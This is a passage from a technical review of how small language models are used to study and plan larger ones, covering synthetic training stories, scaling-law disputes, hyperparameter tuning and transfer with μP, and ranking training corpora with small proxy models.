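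| Parameters in the layers | Deep model | Wide model | Grammar, deep and wide | Consistency, deep and wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 8 layers, width 64 | 2 layers, width 128 | 6.14 and 6.43 | 4.45 and 4.75 |
| 1.6 million | 8 layers, width 128 | 2 layers, width 256 | 7.23 and 7.50 | 7.10 and 7.20 |
| 6.3 million | 8 layers, width 256 | 2 layers, width 512 | 7.72 and 7.72 | 8.02 and 7.90 |
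| 25 million | 8 layers, width 512 | 2 layers, width 1,024 | 8.34 and 8.22 | 8.95 and 8.52 |

In the largest pair, the deep model scores 0.43 higher in consistency but only 0.12 higher in grammar, which fits the hint. In the two smallest pairs, the wide model scores higher in both. That may be because wider models also have larger embeddings, which hold more parameters than the layers do in wide models this small. The smaller differences could easily be noise.

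Bhagavatula said it would be "a really cool result" if the pattern also appeared in larger models. The finding about depth has held reasonably well in them. In *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), a 36-layer model was consistently better than a wider 9-layer model with the same number of parameters, 1.01 billion. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) reports that at 3 billion parameters, ordinary deep models did worse than wide ones because they are hard to train. With a change to the architecture that made training more stable, a 512-layer model beat the wide one, especially on tasks that require reasoning.

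The part about facts has held up less well. In *MobileLLM* (2024), researchers trained 19 models with about 125 million or 350 million parameters and found that deep, thin models did better on most tests. Their advantage was even larger on trivia questions, the opposite of what we would expect from the hint. Other experiments, cited in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), found that the number of facts a model can store depends on its total size, not its shape.

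### Less to learn, or easier words?

Eldan and Li suggested that small models fail because their training data is too broad. A model trained on Wikipedia has to learn English and a huge number of facts at the same time, and a small one may not have the capacity for both. Common and rare tasks seem to compete for a model's parameters in a similar way. A model trained on a narrow set of stories has less to learn than one trained on Wikipedia.

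The losses fit this idea. The TinyStories model with 8.3 million parameters reached a loss of 1.38, which means it gave the correct next token a probability of about 25%. For a 10-million-parameter model on general text, the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues gives a lowest possible loss of 3.59, which corresponds to a probability of at most 2.8%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the models divide text into tokens differently, but the gap is very large.

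Many researchers who cited TinyStories attributed its success to its simple, childlike language. In *Readability ≠ Learnability*, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) tested this by making two sets of stories with the same kind of prompt and the same story features, such as dialogue and twist endings. One set used a small child's vocabulary, and the other used words from the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. The first set scored at a US second-grade level on a standard readability formula, and the second scored between ninth and tenth grade. They then trained models with 262,000 to 33 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and had a large model rate how coherent the trained models' stories were.

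The difficult words did not make the models less coherent. A 33-million-parameter model trained on the GRE stories was about as coherent as Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters on prompts from the GRE dataset. Models trained on the GRE stories also became coherent sooner. They scored above 85 out of 100 after one pass through the data, while models trained on the children's stories started lower and took longer. The GRE stories were themselves slightly more coherent (94.4 against 89.5), which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that small models need childlike language.

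Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick propose that what matters is how repetitive the text is. They counted how many different short sequences of tokens, such as "once upon a", appeared in 100 million tokens of each dataset. The synthetic stories had far fewer than ordinary web text. This was true even of the GRE stories, which were about as hard to read as the web text. They also divided the coherence of each model's output by the coherence of its training data. The ratio was close to 1 for models trained on synthetic stories and much lower for models trained on web text.

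This is good evidence against readability as the explanation, but weaker evidence for repetitiveness. The datasets are either synthetic text or web text, which differ in many other ways. For instance, web text covers more subjects and comes from many writers. A stronger test would vary only repetitiveness. The result doesn't contradict Eldan and Li, since text on fewer subjects is usually more repetitive.

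Coherence did not carry over well to other kinds of text. When Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick gave the GRE models the beginnings of children's stories, the models' coherence dropped sharply. Memorisation apparently doesn't explain the drop, because the models produced many word sequences that don't occur in their training data.

### Simplified text from the web

TinyStories is synthetic, so its success might depend on having a large model write the training data. In *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) instead filtered a large collection of web pages and books, keeping passages in which nearly all the words came from a list of 21,036 found in transcripts of speech to children. They trained 36 models with 1 million to 165 million parameters and tested them on eight standard tasks, using both the original questions and a subset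 with the same simple vocabulary.

The 165-million-parameter model averaged 0.64 on the simple questions, where guessing would give about 0.45. Pythia 1B, an open model about six times larger, averaged 0.62 on the simple questions and 0.61 on the original ones. Muckatira and colleagues concluded that simplifying the language lets small models do tasks that otherwise need larger ones.

The lead over Pythia 1B depends on a single task, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The small model scored 0.79 on the simple version of this task, and Pythia 1B scored 0.50. Without it, the small model averages 0.62 and Pythia 1B averages 0.63, which would still be a good result for a model a sixth of the size. But on the original questions, the small model averaged 0.56, about the same as a Pythia model of its own size (0.57).

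Some abilities did not appear even in models trained on simple text. Large models often do better when the prompt contains a few solved examples, but with four examples, the 165-million-parameter model's average score on seven of the simple tasks fell from 0.62 to 0.54.

The experiment can't separate the effect of easy words from the effect of repetitive text, because filtering by vocabulary makes text both easier to read and more repetitive.

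### Fluent stories and knowledge of grammar

A model can write grammatical stories and still have learned rather little grammar. In *Data Efficient Pre-training for Language Models*, Paraskeva, van Duijn and colleagues (2025) compared TinyStories with the text from BabyLM, a challenge in which researchers train models on a small dataset. The BabyLM text contains about 100 million words from conversations, speech to children, books and Wikipedia. The team trained models with 17 million, 58 million and 91 million parameters on ten amounts of each dataset, using three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 180 training runs.

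After 160 million tokens, the models trained on BabyLM text got 71% to 73% of BLiMP right, while those trained on TinyStories got 61% to 63%. Guessing would give 50%. The TinyStories models stopped improving after about 64 million tokens, and their results varied more between random seeds.

This is compatible with GPT-4 having rated the grammar of TinyStories models as near-perfect. A model writing a story can stick to constructions it knows, while BLiMP tests set constructions, many of which are probably rare in stories for small children. The claim that small models master grammar is therefore true of the sentences they write, but much less true of English in general.

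The two datasets gave closer results on practical tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. After Paraskeva and colleagues trained each model further on the task being tested, the BabyLM models' average scores over the seven tasks were 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points higher. The researchers took their training settings from earlier work on the 58-million-parameter model, so their comparison between sizes is less reliable than their comparison between datasets.

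BabyLM text also has limits. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* reports that models trained on it did no better than chance at understanding phrases like "not to mention", while medium-sized models trained on more data did better than chance.

### Predicting people's choices in experiments

The difference between familiar and unfamiliar material also appears in models far larger than those trained on TinyStories. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) took 14 models already trained on general text, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, and trained them further to predict each participant's next choice in psychology experiments. The training data, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices made by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Oh and Gobet compared these models with Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter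 model that other researchers had trained on the same data.

Model size hardly affected predictions for new participants in familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet focused on eight models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, that could read equally long transcripts. The models' losses ranged only from 0.509 to 0.537, equivalent to giving the participant's actual choice probabilities of 60% and 58%. Training on Psych-101 lowered the loss about ten times as much as using a larger model did.

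Oh and Gobet left each model's original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, called an adapter. With the same adapter capacity as Centaur, a model needed 3 billion parameters to match it, but with four times that capacity, 0.6 billion were enough. The smallest model's result is therefore partly due to its larger adapter, since Centaur was not given one.

On 18 experiments outside the training data, the same eight models had losses from 0.788 to 1.033, equivalent to probabilities of 45% and 36%. This range was almost nine times as wide as on familiar experiments, and the largest model in each family was clearly the best. On the new experiments, only three of the 14 models beat the best model without the extra training, whereas all 14 did on familiar ones.

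A small model can therefore match a much larger one on the kind of material it was trained on and still be much worse at anything new. This can easily mislead researchers who use small models as proxies. Someone who tested these eight models only on familiar experiments would conclude that size makes almost no difference. More varied training data might narrow the gap on new experiments, but Oh and Gobet couldn't measure this because they varied the number of participants in the training data but always included all 160 experiments.

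## Training loss and training recipes

Developers also use small models to plan large ones. Before an expensive training run, they have to decide how many parameters the model will have, how much text to train it on, and which hyperparameters (settings that people choose, such as the learning rate) to use. They usually compare the options by loss, because it changes more smoothly with model size than most test scores do. Even so, the two best-known studies of loss gave opposite advice.

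### How to divide compute between parameters and text

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as compute^0.73 and the best number of training tokens as compute^0.27. By that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues put both exponents at about 0.5, so the same increase in compute should make both the model and the training text about 3.2 times larger. With a millionfold increase in compute, the model would be 24,000 times larger under the 2020 rule and 1,000 times larger under the later one.

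The large models of the time were consistent with the first rule. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and only about half a token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which showed that their rule was better at that scale, but not why the earlier one was wrong.

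Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate schedule. The learning rate normally rises during a warmup at the start of training and then gradually decays. Kaplan and colleagues planned the decay for about 130 billion tokens in every run, so a model trained on only a few billion was still at nearly the full rate, and its loss was higher than necessary. Hoffmann and colleagues also pointed out that many of the earlier models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of their own had more than 500 million. Later work suggests that the difference in model size mattered more than the schedule.

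*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes the disagreement between the two laws to Kaplan and colleagues leaving embeddings out of their parameter counts, which matters much more in small models. By the paper's formula, a model with 1 billion parameters in its layers has another 47 million in its embeddings, or 5% more, while a model with 1 million in its layers has another 4.7 million. Going from 1 million to 10 million parameters in the layers therefore makes the whole model only 3.5 times larger, so counting only the layers makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

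To check, they used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial training curves over Kaplan and colleagues' range of model sizes, leaving out the embeddings. The exponent was 0.74 or 0.78, depending on whose constants they used. They also trained five real models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

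In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues found more causes by reproducing the old result and then removing its peculiarities one at a time. They started from the raw exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues had lowered to 0.73 with a correction for batch size (the amount of text the model reads between updates). They trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters on two collections of web text.

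| Setup, each row adding to the one above | Exponent for model size, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for model size, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 study | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
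| Tune the optimiser for each size (without decay) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The output layer turns the network's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the calculation understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. The warmup lasted 1.57 billion tokens at every model size. Under the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a 10-million-parameter model would train on only 200 million tokens, about an eighth of the warmup. The batch size was also fixed, at about 524,000 tokens, so the same model would get only about 380 updates.

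Hoffmann and colleagues proposed matching the learning-rate decay to each run, but doing so lowered the exponent by only 0.03. Pearce and Song also found that the schedule had little effect. Most of the conflict came from choices that harmed only the small models. Better tuning lowered the loss by up to 0.5 in Porian and colleagues' smallest runs but hardly changed it in their largest. Errors at one end of a fitted line change its slope, and the resulting error in predictions grows the further the line is extended.

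The corrected rule seems fairly robust. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters held despite sizable errors in the parameter counts, although errors that affected small and large models differently could make the ratio vary with compute.

### Scaling laws from 4 million parameters

Many researchers concluded from these problems that models with fewer than 100 million parameters are too small for scaling laws. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that the problems arise because researchers don't tune these models enough. They fitted the usual formula to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, checked it on models with 67 million to 134 million, and tested it on a held-out size, 268 million.

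One study trained models with randomly chosen hyperparameters at each size and kept the best results. With 4 settings per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, there were signs of one, but the results were too noisy to fit. With 64, the law was clear but predicted the results of larger models poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Each of the smallest models trains in under an hour on one GPU, so training 256 of them is practical, but few researchers run that many.

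Other choices mattered less. Adding learning rate decay cut the squared error on the test models by 98%, but the law was recognisable without it. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. This doesn't contradict Pearce and Song, who studied how to divide compute, because a formula can predict loss well under several definitions of size and still imply different best sizes.

Small models are harder to tune because fewer settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries at the larger size therefore have a 73% chance of finding at least one such setting, while the smaller size needs 16 tries for the same chance. Even a gap of 0.1 bits per character is too large for fitting a scaling law. At a typical four characters per token, it equals about 0.28 nats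 per token, roughly the improvement that the formula of Besiroglu and colleagues predicts for going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters.

The number of hyperparameters that matter also falls. Suppose that half the range of each hyperparameter is acceptable. If only one matters, half of all random settings will do, but if four matter independently, only one in sixteen will. Lourie and colleagues estimated this effective number from the spread of losses and found that it dropped to about one as models grew. In their analysis, the expected distance from the best loss shrinks as

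(number of runs)^(−2 / effective number of hyperparameters)

With one effective hyperparameter, four times as many runs cut the distance by a factor of 16. With four, they only halve it.

It is less clear why larger models are easier to tune. Part of the reason may be that small models usually get short training runs, which leave little time to recover from a bad setting. Larger models and more data each made tuning easier, and the two together helped most. But Lourie and colleagues tried many ways to model how the best settings and their losses change with size, and none worked consistently.

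### A test case: where to put normalisation layers

Lourie and colleagues then tried their method on the question of where to put a transformer's normalisation layers, which had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Each block of a transformer adds its output to its input, and normalisation layers keep the resulting numbers at a standard scale. The original transformer of 2017 normalised after the addition ("post-norm"). A 2018 design normalised the input to each block instead ("pre-norm"), which made training more stable. A 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm better for translation with plenty of data. The question was settled only in 2020, when a theoretical analysis supported pre-norm.

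| Parameters | Post-norm runs | Pre-norm runs | Runs that cost as much as one 1-billion-parameter run | Total cost, in 1-billion-parameter runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 511 | 128 | 65,536 | 0.01 |
| 34 million | 512 | 128 | 1,024 | 0.63 |
| 134 million | 128 | 128 | 64 | 4.0 |

Small runs take so little compute because smaller models also train on less text. The whole experiment used about as much compute as 4.6 runs at a billion parameters, nearly all of it on the largest size.

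The laws were fitted to the two smaller sizes, checked on the largest, and then pooled across all three to compare the designs. Pre-norm scaled better over the tested range. Post-norm was harder to tune throughout, even with four times as many tries at the two smaller sizes. At 134 million parameters, many post-norm runs still clustered around a poor loss.

The fit predicted that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at sizes beyond those tested if each design had its own loss floor (the L0 in the formula), but that pre-norm would stay ahead if they shared one. A shared floor seems more natural, since L0 is supposed to describe how unpredictable the text is, regardless of the network. But the runs are too small to test that assumption.

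The experiment would also be more convincing if nobody had known the answer beforehand. The answer may depend on design details, because the 512-layer model in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* used a modified form of post-norm.

### Why long extrapolations fail

Lourie and colleagues tested how far a scaling law fitted to small models could be extrapolated. They fitted the law several times, each time to a separate sample of 128 runs at each of four sizes, from 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves agreed well near those sizes but diverged at larger ones. At very large sizes the loss is close to its floor, and the estimates of that floor varied widely from sample to sample.

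The floor is hard to estimate because curves with different floors can nearly coincide at small model sizes. With unlimited data, the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give a curve with a floor of 1.82. A second curve, with a floor of 1.60, has the same loss at 4 million and at 34 million parameters if A is changed to about 284 and a to about 0.307. Between those sizes the two curves never differ by more than 0.014, which noise from imperfect tuning could easily hide. At 100 billion parameters they differ by 0.17, more than half the drop in loss that the first curve predicts between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters.

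Even a real scaling law can therefore be useless for choosing between two designs at a size much larger than any in the data. Lourie and colleagues recommend comparing designs near the sizes actually trained and checking whether each gets easier to tune as it grows.

If every model in a study trains on 20 tokens per parameter, size and data always rise together, and a formula fitted to the results can't separate their effects well. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), formulas fitted to runs with a single ratio did worse at other ratios. At those other ratios, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula had an average R² of 0.78, and Kaplan and colleagues' older formula had 0.50.

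### Copying settings from a small model to a large one

Training a 100-billion-parameter model 256 times to find good hyperparameters would be too expensive. Researchers can instead measure how the best learning rate changes with model size and extrapolate, or rescale the network so that the best learning rate stays the same. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) called the second approach hyperparameter transfer. Their maximal update parametrization (usually written μP) adjusts each part of the network according to the network's width, the number of units in each layer.

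The table gives the adjustments for a network made 16 times wider and trained with Adam, a common training algorithm whose steps stay roughly the same size however large the calculated correction is.

| Part of the network | Typical size of the random starting weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Weights between hidden layers | Divided by 4 | Divided by 16 |
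| Output layer | Divided by 16 | Divided by 16 |

Each unit in a hidden layer adds up weighted signals from every unit in the previous layer. The weights start out random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel, and making the previous layer 16 times wider makes the sum only about 4 times as large. Dividing the initial weights by 4 corrects for this. Training updates don't cancel in the same way, because they push the weights in directions that match the incoming signals. With 16 times as many small changes, the total change is 16 times as large, so the learning rate has to be divided by 16.

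Looking up an embedding involves no sum over the width, so it needs no correction. During training, the hidden layers' outputs align with the output layer's weights, which makes the terms in that layer's sums cancel less, so its weights start especially small. The scaling of attention scores changes in a similar way.

With these corrections, one training step changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width. Narrow and wide networks then train similarly, so a learning rate that is too high for one is too high for the other. In a network without the corrections, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192.

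Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as the final training run. Variants of the method have since become common in openly documented models. Yang and colleagues say the method doesn't cover settings meant to prevent overfitting, such as dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

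### How well the method holds up

The original method deals mainly with width. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, found that the best learning rate did not carry over to a different batch size or a longer training run without further rules. Under their rules, the learning rate doubles when the batch is four times as large, and halves when the model trains on four times as much text at the same batch size.

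With these additions, they tuned a 50-million-parameter model and used its settings in a run with about 600 times as much compute. They also tried giving each type of component its own settings. In the small model, this made training 2.3 times as fast as with the best shared settings. The large run still trained faster with separate settings, but only by a factor of 1.32. One would expect a smaller speed-up if larger models are less sensitive to tuning.

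The theory behind μP has weaker support than the method itself. It assumes that weight updates align with a layer's inputs much better than the existing weights do, and that this advantage grows with width. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in language models and found that it held only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay was the main reason that narrow and wide models kept training similarly. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, and it had this effect only if the rate of shrinking did not fall along with the learning rate. The researchers could get most of the benefit of μP by using a stronger warmup.

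Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) gave a different explanation in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*. They compared μP with a standard setup that divides every learning rate by the width, and tested all 16 combinations of the four remaining differences. Nearly all of μP's advantage came from its higher learning rate for the embeddings. With that one change, the standard setup's learning rates transferred almost as well as μP's.

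These explanations are partly compatible, because Kalra and Barkeshli reduced the hidden layers' learning rate in both setups, so they could not measure that reduction's effect. But it is hard to know when a method will stop working if nobody is sure why it works.

μP may already do worse than simple extrapolation in some large runs. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The models had 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, and two versions of each were trained on 500 billion tokens. One version took its learning rate from an extended form of μP, tuned on a 2-billion-parameter model. The other used a formula fitted to models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters, in which the best learning rate falls by 14% when model size doubles and by 22%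 when the data doubles. The versions that used the formula did better on tests of academic knowledge in English and Chinese.

Zhou and colleagues also found that tuning the embeddings separately brought no significant gain, which is hard to reconcile with the result of Kalra and Barkeshli. Their comparison covers only one architecture and one way of extending μP, so it doesn't show that transfer fails at large scale in general. In both approaches, the settings came from smaller models.

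### When equal loss means equal ability

These findings about loss are useful mainly if a lower loss makes a model better at things people care about. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 saved copies of models to find out what determines the relationship between loss on general text and loss on test questions. They based the loss on test questions on how much probability a model gave to the correct answer.

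Models trained on the same data fell on nearly the same curve, and changing the training data moved the whole curve. Model size, learning rate and the length of text a model could process at once made almost no difference. Even replacing a Llama transformer with Mamba, which has no attention heads, changed little. The four models below have 417 million or 421 million parameters and were each trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, and C4 is a more general one.

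| Model and training data | Average loss on five general text collections | Loss on MMLU (academic questions) | Loss on PIQA (everyday physical tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.96 |
| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.94 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 3.76 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 3.73 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss on general text, but the one trained on educational pages is far better at academic questions and somewhat worse at everyday tasks. Models of different designs seem to learn roughly the same mix of skills by the time they reach a given loss, provided they are trained on the same data. Training on different data changes which skills they learn, so two models can then have the same average loss but different abilities.

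The rule has limits even when the data is fixed. Some models that use the same table for their embeddings and output layer were off the curve, possibly for that reason. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite a training method that gradually adds layers and changes the relationship. Test scores can also jump or stall while the loss falls smoothly.

Lourie and colleagues rely on this rule when they judge designs by loss alone. They checked it in their experiment, where pre-norm and post-norm models with the same loss got similar scores on simple science questions and a few other tasks. They restrict their method to changes in the model or its training settings, because a lower loss after a change of data might only mean that the new text is easier to predict.

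## Choosing training data with small models

Developers also have to choose what text to train on, and Lourie and colleagues' method doesn't cover that choice. Developers usually train a small model on each candidate corpus (a large collection of text), give all the models the same test, and train the large model on the corpus whose model scored best.

Small models can show which training corpus is better for a large model if the corpora rank in the same order at both sizes, even when the scores differ. Suppose a small model gets 30% of the test questions right after training on one corpus and 33% after training on another, while a large model gets 60% and 61%. The scores and the gap have changed, but the second corpus is better at both sizes. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey of methods for combining sources of text, calls the assumption that the order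 stays the same "rank invariance".

### Ranking 25 corpora

Checking the assumption takes a lot of compute, because it requires training the large model even on the corpora that did worse with small models. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this for 25 corpora in *DataDecide*. Some were well-known collections of web text, and others were variants of these, for example without computer code, without Reddit posts, or with only the 10% of pages that a quality filter rated highest. For each corpus they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds, which makes 1,050 models. They budgeted 100 tokens per parameter at every size, but stopped two of the three seeds early for models below 1 billion parameters.

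Magnusson and colleagues ranked the 25 corpora by the average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks of the billion-parameter models trained on them, and then checked how well smaller models predicted that ranking. Their measure, decision accuracy, is the share of corpus pairs in which the same corpus comes out ahead at both model sizes. Models with 150 million parameters got about 80% of the 300 pairs right and about 60 pairs wrong, whereas guessing would get 150 wrong.

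Some of those 60 mistakes probably matter little, because decision accuracy counts a wrong choice between two corpora that perform almost equally the same as one between two that perform very differently. The target ranking is also slightly uncertain. For some corpora, accuracy on most benchmarks varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points, even at a billion parameters, and averaging over three seeds removes only part of that variation.

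Training the small model took about 1.9% as much compute as training the target. The small model has 150 million parameters and trained on 15 billion tokens, while the target has 1.18 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, and trained on 100 billion tokens. By the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token, the small run takes 1.4 × 10^19 operations and the target run takes 7.1 × 10^20. Trying all 25 corpora at the small size takes about half as much compute as one target run.

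The compute needed for a good prediction depends heavily on the benchmark. Rankings on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, could be predicted with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. HellaSwag, in which the model picks a sensible ending for a short passage, needed far more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, no smaller model predicted the ranking much better than chance.

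Magnusson and colleagues also tried fitting a scaling law to each corpus, but none of the eight versions they tried gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at a single size. They fitted one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to accuracy, extended both to the target, and ranked the corpora by predicted accuracy. In principle this should work better than a ranking at one size, because it can predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow.

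A likely reason is that the extrapolations weren't precise enough. Even when fitted to every size below the target, the better versions missed the true accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, which could easily put two similar corpora in the wrong order. The success of single-size rankings suggests that few corpora overtake one another in this range. But the measured curves often crossed, and Magnusson and colleagues found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

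### A small change in learning rate can change the winner

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every corpus at a given size, but different corpora work best with different settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a small change in learning rate can reverse which of two corpora looks better. They trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and on a version of it with a stricter filter against repetitive documents. DCLM gave a lower loss and better benchmark scores at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better on both at a slightly higher rate that is also common.

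Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with an approximation for a single training step. If η is the learning rate, then

change in test loss ≈ −η × a + ½ × η² × b

Here a measures how well the direction in which the training text pushes the parameters agrees with the direction that would reduce the test loss. The number b measures how sharply the test loss curves along the way, so a large b means that a long step overshoots. An invented example shows how the winner can change:

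| Learning rate | Corpus A (a = 1.0, b = 10) | Corpus B (a = 0.9, b = 4) | Better corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0095 | −0.0088 | A |
| 0.05 | −0.0375 | −0.0400 | B |

Training on corpus A moves the parameters in a better direction, but long steps reduce its benefit more. The ranking of the two corpora changes where the two expressions are equal, at η = 2 × (1.0 − 0.9) / (10 − 4), or about 0.033.

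They propose training the small models at a very low learning rate, so that the term with a dominates. This term ranks corpora almost identically at different model sizes. Wang and colleagues summed it over the first 2,000 steps for GPT-2 models with 125 million and 774 million parameters. At low learning rates, the rank correlation between the two sizes was above 0.98, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

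It is less obvious why such a ranking should also hold for a large model trained at a normal rate, since models trained at such a low learning rate perform poorly. Wang and colleagues prove that a low learning rate preserves the order of two corpora in random feature models, a much simplified kind of network, if the network is wide enough. The evidence for real language models is experimental.

They tested 23 data recipes, including mixtures of sources, standard web corpora, and corpora with different filters. For each recipe, they separately tuned the learning rate, batch size and weight decay of the large target model, which had 774 million parameters. When the small models were trained at standard learning rates, the rank correlation between their results and the tuned target's was below 0.75. At rates below 10^-4, it rose above 0.92 for all three small models. Choosing from the recipes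 that ranked best at the standard rate could leave the tuned target's loss more than 0.25 higher than necessary.

The paper gives two values for the low learning rate in its main example, where a 125-million-parameter model's ranking of the recipes has a correlation above 0.95 with a billion-parameter model's. The rate is 10^-5 in the introduction and 10^-6 in a figure caption, which are 30 and 300 times lower than the standard rate of 3 × 10^-4. The discrepancy hardly affects the advice, because Wang and colleagues recommend the whole range from 10^-6 to 10^-5. Much lower rates fail because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic starts to round the updates away at about 10^-7.

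Wang and colleagues also define the best corpus differently. They judge a corpus by the large model it gives after the settings are tuned for that corpus, whereas Magnusson and colleagues keep the settings fixed. The best corpus can differ between the two definitions. Among six mixtures of web text, one with 70% higher-rated text looked best at a learning rate of 3 × 10^-3. When each mixture had its own best rate, a mixture with only 50% higher-rated text beat it by more than 0.05 in loss.

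The second definition seems better for a company that will tune its large model, and the first for someone who plans to copy a standard recipe. A ranking can carry over from small to large models under fixed settings and still be wrong for a tuned model, if the settings favour the same corpora at both sizes. The 80% decision accuracy and the 0.95 correlation can't be compared directly, because they come from different corpora, measures and targets.

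### How small is too small?

Training data can affect small and large models in similar ways even when the small model is very weak. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten sets of training data and measured their loss on six test sets. The losses of the 57-million-parameter models closely tracked those of the largest models, which were 13 times bigger and used 175 times more compute. The 40-million-parameter models used 370 times less compute than the largest, and their losses still tracked well on four test sets but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of factual questions.

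On HellaSwag, some of the small models did no better than guessing, yet their losses still rose and fell with those of the large model as the training data changed. This is possible because a model can give the right ending slightly more probability and still choose a wrong one. The losses often moved together on individual HellaSwag questions too, but less often on individual SQuAD questions.

The smallest model size that ranks training data reliably seems to depend on the test and on how different the candidate datasets are. *Olmix* (2026) compared mixtures of sources and found that models with 15 million parameters or more ranked them much as billion-parameter models did, with a correlation of about 0.89, while models with 1 million parameters reached only 0.73. The failure at 40 million parameters therefore doesn't set a general lower limit. Six of the ten datasets in the study by Khaddaj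 and colleagues came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and datasets that differ this much are probably easier to rank correctly than two versions of the same web crawl.

### Benchmarks that can tell corpora apart

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing two quantities to explain why ARC Easy gives reliable rankings when other benchmarks don't. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is how much one model's score fluctuates over the last few saved copies from its training run, measured as the standard deviation divided by the average.

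For example, suppose 25 small models score between 40% and 50%, with an average of 45%. The signal is 10/45, or 0.22. If one model's score typically fluctuates by 0.9 points near the end of training, the noise is 0.9/45, or 0.02, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 11. If it fluctuates by 4.5 points, the ratio is 2.2, and much of the ranking may be due to chance.

Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well, but their ratio explained about 63% of the differences in accuracy between benchmarks. Calculating the ratio also takes little compute, since it requires no large models. The signal depends only on the two most extreme models, so a single terrible corpus could make a benchmark look better at separating the rest than it is. But Heineman and colleagues tried about 20 other measures of spread, and many gave similar results.

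A benchmark's ratio often improves if researchers use a continuous measure, the probability the model gives to the correct answer, instead of counting right answers. Heineman and colleagues used bits per byte, which is the loss on the correct answer divided by its length. The table shows how well results from 150-million-parameter models predicted the ranking of Magnusson and colleagues' 25 corpora for billion-parameter models.

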